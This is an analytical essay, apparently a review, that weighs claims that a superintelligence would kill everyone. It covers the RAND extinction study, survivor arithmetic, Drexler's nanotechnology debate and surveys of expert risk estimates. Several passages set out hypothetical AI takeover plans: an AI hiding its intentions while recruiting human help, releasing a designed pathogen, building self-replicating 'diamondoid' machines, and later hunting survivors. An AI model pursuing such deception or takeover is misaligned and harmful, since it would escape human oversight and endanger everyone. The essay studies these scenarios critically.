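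In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be ineffective against mirror bacteria. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away, and wrote that nobody should do so unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

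Some of the authors had themselves hoped to create mirror cells. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to restrict, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has since recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Deciding which research to restrict is difficult because individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and might make useful medicines.

This case suggests that scientists can take a catastrophe seriously before it begins. It also shows that people may give up research they had wanted to pursue, although that is easier when the product is a decade away and no company expects to earn billions from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want something similar for superintelligence. But the biologists could name the mechanism they feared, and other biologists could check each part of it against what they already knew about immunity, whereas nobody can check the goals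 of a superintelligence that way.

Even this warning is not a prediction that everyone would die. It describes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species, not all of them. That would be an unprecedented disaster, but some people might find ways to protect themselves.

### From most people to everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone would die. In *Book Review*, a LessWrong reviewer stresses that they mean this literally, and says he would add only "probably". So it matters how much harder it is to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone.

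Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction, and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked whether it could, using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

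They found that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Ordinary global warming would also leave places to live. But the team thought an AI could make the planet uninhabitable by secretly having vast quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases manufactured. They also considered disease a plausible threat, since designed pathogens might kill almost everyone they infected.

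The difficulty with disease lies in the word "almost". In a simple model, the number of survivors is:

Survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

The table applies this to a world of 8.2 billion people.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. On that view, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million. Making it deadlier would not be enough, because even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave 820,000 survivors if it missed one person in 10,000. Many of them would probably live together in remote or sealed-off communities, which would give them a better chance of rebuilding than the same number of people scattered at random. A few thousand people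 spread across several continents might never find one another.

Some people might be immune and survive, since immune systems differ and no plague in history has killed everyone. But natural immunity may not protect against something our ancestors never encountered, such as mirror life. People who know that a deadly disease is spreading can also protect themselves by isolating, cleaning the air they breathe and looking for treatments, and they could use their own AI systems to help. In the book's story, though, the AI they turn to for treatment belongs to the attacker.

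An AI also needs electricity, cooling and spare parts for its computers, and people currently operate the power stations, mines and chip factories that supply them. If an AI killed everyone before it had robots to do this work, its hardware would eventually fail. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. This gives humanity some time, but the time helps only if people realise what is happening. The AI's dependence on people also explains why the disease in Sable's story comes before the end and doesn't kill everyone.

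Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. They thought it plausible that somebody might build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer concludes that the danger is real enough to justify research on AI safety, but too uncertain to justify giving up AI's benefits.

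Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the first requirement, because in their comparison with orangutans the harm is a side effect of people wanting the land. The RAND team's list covers an AI that sets out to exterminate people with known weapons, but not one that wants the planet for something else.

The RAND study considers only three known threats, which also limits what it can establish. Showing that nuclear weapons would leave survivors doesn't rule out a method that no human has thought of, though an AI using such a method would still have to reach everyone and keep its own machines running. The study is good evidence that extinction takes much more than a terrible disease, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence could do everything else required.

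### Catastrophes that end the future, and endings without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three permanent outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and permanent disempowerment. They argue that someone who predicts extinction, rather than only disaster, has to explain why people would fail to stop the process, why nobody would adapt to it, and why no group anywhere would survive.

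Some existential outcomes pass through a catastrophe and others don't. A pandemic that nobody recovers from belongs to the first kind. In the second kind, people hand over one decision after another to machines because the machines are better at making them, until nobody can take the decisions back. No single day need be a disaster, and people might stay healthy and rich throughout. The total probability is the sum of the two:

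P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes after a catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities, and they warn that a catastrophe may not be permanent even if people have not recovered from it by a given date.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a probability of 40%, that Q is 90%, and that the chance of an existential outcome occurring without a catastrophe is 30%. The catastrophe then contributes 4 percentage points, and the total is 34%. If better shelters and vaccine stockpiles raised Q to 99%, the total would fall only to 30.4%. With these numbers, how many people could survive a pandemic would hardly affect the probability of doom, because most of it comes from losing control without a catastrophe.

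The obstacles the RAND team describes would matter far more to a prediction of literal extinction. Suppose a catastrophe is certain and is the only way extinction could happen. Someone who is 95% confident that everyone will die must then give humanity at most a 5% chance of surviving as a species. The obstacles are reasons to put that chance higher, at least when the catastrophe is a disease.

### Finishing the work slowly

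One reply to the RAND study is that it assumes the AI would act quickly. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a commenter argues that an AI in control of humanity could take its time killing everyone. It could order some people to kill others, or have a few of them make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides show that this doesn't take advanced technology. If humans never regained control, the AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan it chose.

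If this reply is right, a disease would only have to leave the survivors too few and too disorganised to resist, because the AI could look for them later. It would not have to reach every island and research station. Even if isolation protected people from the disease, it wouldn't protect them indefinitely from an AI that controlled the rest of the planet. The 820,000 survivors in the table would make little difference if the AI could also supply its own power and repairs, but they might outlast it if it could not.

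However, the reply explains how an AI could kill the survivors, but not why it would. A few thousand farmers with no electricity could not build the rival superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to guard against. The more human power a disease had destroyed, the less safety the AI would gain by hunting down the survivors. Its other motive, using resources, would be weak at first but would grow as its industry spread towards the places where people still lived.

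The last humans' survival would then depend on whether the AI was willing to leave them somewhere to live, which Christiano and Soares disagree about when they discuss slight kindness. Without such a place, they would probably die as the AI's factories changed the air, the water or the temperature. If the AI did leave them one, humanity would still be doomed in the sense of losing its future for good, but some people would survive, so the book's title would be wrong.

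## Molecular nanotechnology as a route

The book's story about Sable ends with humanity killed by technology that nobody has yet built. The most important is molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that make products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules one by one. A superintelligence with such machines would no longer need people to run its power stations and could reach survivors on any island. For at least a decade, Yudkowsky used them as his standard example of how an AI might kill everyone. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could ever build them.

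### From Feynman to the assembler

In a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman considered how far people could miniaturize things. He estimated that all the books ever written contained about 10^15 bits of information. At 100 atoms per bit, they would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, a barely visible speck of dust. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a two-terabyte memory card still holds only about a fifty-seventh of those 10^15 bits. They admire Feynman's method of looking at what nature already does, checking it against physics, and predicting what engineers would eventually manage.

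Feynman also imagined factories that build smaller factories, until the smallest could assemble products with atomic precision. Eric Drexler developed this idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, proposing "assemblers" that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. According to Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler thought assemblers could build almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and open up the solar system. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth. Tough artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days, a danger now known as grey goo.

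Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, describes the engineering behind molecular nanotechnology. Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to shaking a bag of Lego and hoping the bricks join up. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would form chemical bonds one at a time by pushing each molecule into place. One of his designs is a set of gears made of about 3,500 atoms, a third as many as in haemoglobin. He often chose a design because he could analyse it, even if another might have worked better. For example, his computers use sliding diamond rods because electronic computers of that size were harder to analyse in 1992. He meant his results as a minimum for what was possible, but they were only theoretical.

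### Outdoing the cell

Yudkowsky and Soares start their own argument for such machines with the machinery in cells. A protein called kinesin hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Another protein supplies the cell with energy with the help of a rotor, which a flow of protons turns much as a river turns a water wheel. Molecular machines are therefore possible, and so are molecular factories that copy themselves, since algae already do it.

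They then argue that evolution is limited because it can only build on changes that are immediately useful. Suppose an improvement requires five genes together, and a tenth of the population has each one. Only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for natural selection to spread the combination. Evolution also can't easily redesign existing structures. One nerve between the brain and the throat took a direct route in fish, but in giraffes it runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, covering some fifteen feet. An arm for placing atoms would be useless until it was complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if it were fairly easy to build.

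Evolution also works with weak material. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape, and the forces holding the folds together are at least ten times, and possibly hundreds of times, weaker than the bonds between atoms in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares think proteins evolved this way because a small mutation in a loosely held protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works, which gives natural selection variants to act on. If strong bonds held the protein rigid, fewer mutations would lead to anything useful.

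Engineers don't have these restrictions, so they can use stiffer materials and change many parts at once. Aircraft already carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a sphere of diamond or sapphire a thousandth of a millimetre across that would hold oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. By his calculations it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, and a person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this design might not work, but they argue that a thousand designs can fail as long as one succeeds, as happened with aeroplanes.

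The argument about cells is sound, but it only proves that protein machines can copy themselves in water. Nature contains no dry diamond machines that build things from single atoms, which may be because evolution couldn't reach them or because they don't work. The giraffe's nerve is a good example of evolution failing to reach a better design, but it doesn't show whether the same thing happened with diamond.

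Weak bonds may also be better engineering than they look. The physicist Richard Jones argued in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* that conditions inside a cell are very different from those in a factory. Heat keeps every molecule jostling, water resists the movement of such small objects as treacle would resist larger ones, and surfaces cling to each other. Cells use these conditions by letting floppy parts bump around until they fit together. Rigid gears and conveyor belts would have to withstand the same jostling and clinging. Jones therefore expected nanotechnology to do better by imitating biology than by shrinking machinery.

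Ribosomes can make only proteins, but proteins can arrange other substances, which is how bodies make bone and trees make wood. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an AI could design proteins to build the first tools for handling stronger materials, then use those tools to make better tools.

### The diamondoid scenario

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario follows this path. An AI with internet access designs some proteins, orders them from a company that makes custom proteins, and pays or persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds more advanced machines and eventually "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines of diamond-like material that live on sunlight and air. These multiply, spread around the world on the wind, get into people's bodies, and then kill everyone at the same moment.

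*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an investigation by a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, traces the phrase to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. No scientific paper used it. "Diamondoid" alone is a real term, usually for a family of very stable molecules whose carbon atoms form cages, as in diamond. The small group of researchers who favour Drexler's ideas use it more loosely, for almost any strong, stiff material at that scale.

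Yudkowsky calls the scenario a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If a human can think of a plan that would kill everyone in a second, a much cleverer mind should be able to find one at least as good. This argument holds only if the human's plan would work. If nobody can make dry machines that build copies of themselves from air, the scenario's defenders need another example.

### How fast replicators could multiply

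The scenario gets its speed from repeated doubling. Suppose the first machine weighs a picogram, or 10^−15 kg, about as much as a bacterium. Reaching 10^15 kg, roughly the mass of the carbon in all living things, would mean multiplying by 10^30. The number of doublings, n, is therefore:

2^n = 10^30, so n = 30 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 100

Yudkowsky and Soares say that by Drexler's conservative calculations, the machines could double every hour, so 100 doublings would take just over four days. Nearly all the growth would come in the last ten hours, when their total weight would increase about a thousandfold.

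The same calculation gives an equally alarming result for ordinary bacteria. The fastest double every 15 to 20 minutes, so if nothing limited them, a single cell's descendants would reach the same mass in less than a day and a half. In practice bacteria run out of food. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked what would limit "ecophagy", the eating of the living world, by self-replicating machines. He calculated that without any limits, a replicator of 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds would, with its copies, consume the living world in a little over two hours.

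Wind would carry the machines across the Earth in about a month from a single place, or in about six hours from 10,000 places. A shortage of raw materials could slow them more than distance. The designs that Freitas examined need sulphur, and living things contain so little of it that each copy might take up to 41 times as long to make. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* similarly points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria in nature. A careful designer could avoid most of the scarce elements, though. One of the parts in Freitas's study was already 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

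Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. This would slow the growth in the number of replicators but not stop it, because a machine that makes three working copies before failing still leaves more machines than before.

The strictest limit in Freitas's analysis is heat. He assumes that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules per kilogram. In the last doubling, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^23 joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 33 days. The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster when it is hotter. The shortest possible time for the last doubling is therefore:

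Time = heat released / (heat radiated per second at the final temperature − heat received from the Sun per second)

| Rise in the Earth's average temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months |
| 19°C | about 4 months |
| 92°C, enough to boil water | about 12 days |

Machines that worked faster than those in the last row would give off enough heat to boil the material they consume. Drexler has suggested that they might in theory waste only a thousandth as much energy, which would cut the 12 days to about a quarter of an hour. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve that efficiency.

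Freitas separately analyzes machines that run on air and sunlight, the closest of his cases to Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria. He calculated that a single machine could multiply enough to block all sunlight in two days. Anyone watching for a 1% drop in sunlight would notice it only three and a half hours before total darkness. After that, the machines would shade one another and could no longer multiply exponentially, so they would take another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

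In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this paper for the claim that machines could black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". This combines two separate calculations. Freitas estimates that airborne machines could black out the sky in two days, but that consuming the biosphere would take 20 months if warming stays at 4°C. A dark sky would eventually kill most plants and the people who depend on them, but that would take longer than three days.

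Yudkowsky and Soares do correct Freitas on how fast such a process could go. He believed he had found the maximum speed, but he had given his airborne machines heavy shields because Drexler had assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a machine. Drexler chose that assumption to make his own task harder, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it is false. The shield makes up about 99% of the mass of Freitas's machine, and by his formulas, unshielded machines would darken the sky in about eleven hours instead of two days. Since some of his other assumptions err in the opposite direction, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They think consuming the biosphere might take as little as three hours or as long as thirty days, but almost certainly not three years.

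However, removing the shield does not solve the problem of heat. To consume the biosphere in three hours without boiling the Earth's surface, the machines could waste at most about a hundredth of the energy that Freitas assumed. The three-hour figure therefore rests on a guess about their efficiency, which nobody can measure because no such machine has been built.

Freitas concluded that people who kept watch could detect every one of these attacks early and stop it. But the defenders in his scenarios have nanotechnology as good as the attacker's. For instance, they clear the air with an extremely fine net that tiny flying robots drag around the world. If a superintelligence had invented the technology and nobody else had it, people might see the sky dim but have no way to clear it.

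### Fingers, water and dry chemistry

This arithmetic assumes that the machines can exist, and the chemist Richard Smalley thought they couldn't. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with getting him interested in nanotechnology. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections to assemblers. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold every atom involved, but its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

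Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded without being held. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so an assembler that used them couldn't make anything that water would spoil. Living things have made wood and bone, but never steel or a silicon crystal. An assembler that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

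Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together in a dry environment. Because the machine would keep molecules apart until they were meant to react, it would avoid most unwanted reactions. He claimed that suitable reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked to be "very, very short".

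Drexler had the stronger case in the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's later question was a good one, and Drexler answered it with calculations but no experiment. The protein route that Yudkowsky and Soares propose doesn't answer it either. Proteins help make bone and wood, but Smalley had already included both among the things life can build.

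Three years later the US National Research Council reviewed the government's nanotechnology programme in *A Matter of Size* (2006), which took neither side. *A Matter of Size* concluded, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *molecular manufacturing* (2010), that people could calculate how fast, accurate and efficient molecular manufacturing systems might be, but that what the systems would eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and nor could the best route to building them. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the reviewers found no experiments that could support predictions of reliability, and asked for some. The institute, which Drexler co-founded, was fairly pleased with that request.

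The exchange with Smalley also showed how far Drexler's plans had moved from grey goo. He wrote that his factories would have "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would need electricity, cooling, and a simple fuel such as propane or acetylene, so it could not escape into the wild. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing does not need machines that survive and copy themselves on their own, and that someone would have to build such machines deliberately.

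Yudkowsky's scenario requires free-living machines. Unlike a desktop machine, a diamondoid bacterium has to find its own materials and energy, survive the weather and carry its whole factory with it. Even if Drexler was right about his factories, building Yudkowsky's machines would take a further step. Drexler and Phoenix's safety argument is about what manufacturers have reason to build, but a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people might well choose to build free-living machines.

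### What happened in the laboratory

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s, tried to build what Drexler had described. It planned to assemble diamond structures in large quantities by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes what happened to the project.

Nearly all the work on molecular nanotechnology was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool has to form a bond with its cargo and then break it, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then tearing it away. In the simulation, the tool reached the surface without trouble, but when it pulled back, it took less energy for the carbon atoms to come away with it than to stay on the surface. The better of the two designs failed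 four times out of five, and the other failed every time. Two tools that touched each other could also fuse. Although the tool has no fingers, these failures look much like Smalley's problem of sticky fingers.

A later, more detailed simulation found that the better tool worked every time. titotal finds this hard to believe, but one reader thinks the physics could allow it. So theorists disagreed about whether the first step of the process would succeed 20% of the time or always, and nobody had done the experiment to settle it.

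Only one experimental team joined the project, under Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had previously written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas. It gave up on diamond after ten months. An experimenter has to see the atoms on the surface to tell whether the tool has left two atoms behind, and apparently only one group had ever managed that with the kind of diamond the team needed. The team moved to silicon and made a tiny switch that it could flip by pushing with the tip of a microscope. titotal found hardly any mention of diamond mechanosynthesis in the scientific literature after 2013, and in 2023 called the research "fairly dead". A reader replied that two or three private companies were still working on it.

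Other kinds of nanotechnology have made much more progress. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials by sliding xenon atoms into place, and in 2003 another team moved selected silicon atoms using only mechanical force. A British team made a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down, though the arm works by chemical changes in a liquid. Researchers can fold DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one group used a robot made of DNA against tumours in mice.

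Protein design, the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, has advanced the most. He recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says he has heard this less often since AlphaFold. In 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs proteins that don't exist in nature. The viruses with AI-written genomes followed in 2025. These successes make the start of the scenario much more believable than it was when Yudkowsky first described it. But they all involve the wet chemistry of living things, so they don't show whether proteins could build the dry machines that come next.

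### How much would need testing

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a technology can be physically possible but still beyond an early superintelligence's reach. Their "best guess" is that molecular nanotechnology would be within reach, because the task "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They also believe a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person.

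How much that speed would help depends on how much of the work is thinking. titotal guesses that at the present rate Drexler's factories are at least 60 years away, if they ever come. If thinking took up 90% of those 60 years and physical work the other 10%, an AI that thought 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in two days but still need six years for the physical work. If physical work made up only 1%, the whole project would take about seven months. The AI could finish within a week only if physical work made up no more than about 0.02%.

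The AI might also reduce the physical work by automating the laboratory, but titotal points out that building an automated laboratory would itself be a huge project. The AI couldn't use nanotechnology for this because it wouldn't have any yet.

A better theorist might also need fewer experiments. The strongest point in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares's guess is that the equations that govern atoms are well known. But nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations, and good ones can take a supercomputer weeks. One reader remarked that a patient AI could easily wait weeks or even months. Another argued that the AI would need far better computers to design nanotechnology, and would need nanotechnology to build those computers.

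The history of the diamond project counts against the guess. The theorists had spent years improving their tools before an experimenter found that he couldn't see the surface well enough to use them. A superintelligence would surely have foreseen some such problems, but to succeed with little testing it would have to foresee nearly all of them, in a field with hardly any results to learn from. Even with viruses, which biologists know far better, most of the AI-written designs failed, and the researchers found out which ones by making them. The guess is reasonable for proteins, where there is plenty of data and a test can take days. For dry machines there is very little evidence to support it, though that doesn't show it is wrong.

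titotal concludes that building such machines would be a poor plan for an enemy of humanity, and that people would have a very good chance of catching it in the attempt. He limits this to roughly the next decade and assumes no sudden explosion in AI's abilities. Several readers complained that this leaves out the very thing Yudkowsky is worried about. titotal replied that he had set out to examine one proposed weapon and had never claimed to refute the case for AI risk as a whole.

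### The case without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even a complete refutation of Drexler changes little. They write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument, because humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology were possible.

titotal's readers argued over whether a claim should be able to survive the loss of its favourite example so easily. One imagined a passenger, Alice, who says again and again that a ship will sink because its boilers are going to explode. An engineer shows that the boilers are fine, and Alice says that in that case the ship will hit a sandbar. She may be right, but the reader thought that everyone should now be a little less worried. Another reader objected that the real claim was that a saboteur was on board, and that the boilers were only one thing he might attack. The first reader's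 point holds even then. If people who believe in the saboteur pick the clearest way he could sink the ship, and it turns out not to work, he is probably somewhat less dangerous than they thought.

How much less certain doom is without nanotechnology depends on how much the prediction relied on it. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. She gives it a 50% chance of getting nanotechnology in time, and is certain it would win if it did. To be consistent, she must also think it would have a 98% chance of winning without nanotechnology. If she has been picturing everyone falling dead in the same second, she may find on reflection that she is much less sure it would win using hacking, persuasion, disease and ordinary robots.

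Such a contest would also take longer, because an AI without machines that grow from air and sunlight would depend on human industry until it had built its own. It could still win, but killing everyone would require mines, factories and robots to spread across the planet over years or decades. That process is far more ordinary than the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, and people could see it coming.

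## How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody can test in advance whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, by nanotechnology or any other route, so every probability of doom is a judgement. Several groups have surveyed many people, hoping that individual errors would cancel out. Most of the answers are far below 95%. How much that counts against Yudkowsky and Soares depends on who answered, what they were asked, and whether anyone is good at answering it.

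### What the surveys found

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences what they expect from AI. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) presents the latest round, which the researchers answered in December 2024. AI Impacts asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

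The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51%, an increase of at most 13 percentage points.

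In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk agreed to publish their estimates. They were much more worried than the researchers, but their median estimate was still only 25%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, was more thorough in its tournament in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money if they succeeded. The results appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

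Philip Tetlock, who helped run that tournament, is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The economist Tim Harford described it in a Financial Times column in September 2026. A panel of more than 270 experts assembled for the MIT AI Risk Initiative answered a different question, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity* (2026).

| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Result |
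|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Quartiles 1%, 10% and 25% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5–95% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Quartiles 0.25%, 3% and 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Quartiles near 0%, 0.38% and 1% |
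| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI killing about a billion people | Under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 |
| MIT panel, 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

The quartiles in the first row come from Hanania, who asks what a non-expert should do with them. A quarter of the researchers put the danger at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

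None of these groups gave odds on the conditional claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make. An unconditional 25% is compatible with a conditional 95% if superintelligence has about a 26% chance of being built in time (0.26 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25). The safety leaders' median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033, so few of them can think superintelligence that unlikely unless they expect governments to stop it or methods to change. Most of them probably reject the claim of near-certain doom, but nobody can work out their conditional probabilities from what they published.

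### Who answered

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. About 1,490 people answered some version of the extinction question, and about 760 of them, fewer than 4% of the people invited, gave a probability of 10% or more. The survey is a good guide to the field if the people who didn't answer hold similar views to those who did, but we can't tell from the replies alone whether they do.

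If the survey estimates are wrong, it's hard to say even whether they are too high or too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes the estimates of danger too high, because anyone who believes that AI will transform the world also has a reason to fear it. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on, but including more of them would not move the estimates in a single direction, because their views differ.

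Selection is easier to see in smaller groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question before the event started. Their mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most. But the altered question also specified "unimpeded" AI progress, and more than two years had passed, so the gap has several possible causes.

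The safety leaders are a selected group too, since people who consider a disaster impossible rarely make a career of preventing it. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared much of the same outlook. Even so, only nine of the 59 gave an estimate of 70% or more. Although selection may have inflated the estimates, the highest was 95%, the lowest figure that counts here as near-certainty. That comparison needs some care, because the estimates also allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence.

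Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

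Surveying AI models avoids the problem of people choosing whether to reply. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. But language models learn from text in which people quote one another's figures, and 10% is among the most common, so the models' agreement adds little evidence about the actual risk.

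### Which question they answered

Careful surveys also get very different answers to questions that sound alike. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the dates should be close. The median answer was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years. In 2023 the gap was 69 years.

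Wording also affected the answers about extinction. AI Impacts used four wordings in 2023, and according to its *FAQ* (2025), where Katja Grace defends the survey's methods, the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways that AI might cause extinction or disempowerment, so a catastrophe of that kind can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Naming a specific danger apparently made it easier to imagine.

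Definitions also change the results. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050. AI Impacts' 2016 respondents said 2061. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, a much easier test than AI Impacts' standard of outperforming everyone at everything, so the later date doesn't show that experts had become more cautious.

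For the same reason, averaging the rows of the table would be misleading. The MIT panel's figure and the AI researchers' figure are both 10%, but a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count under the panel's question. The safety leaders' 25% does not contradict the AI forecasters' figure of under 5% for a billion deaths by 2050, because the leaders were also counting disempowerment. One leader put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence.

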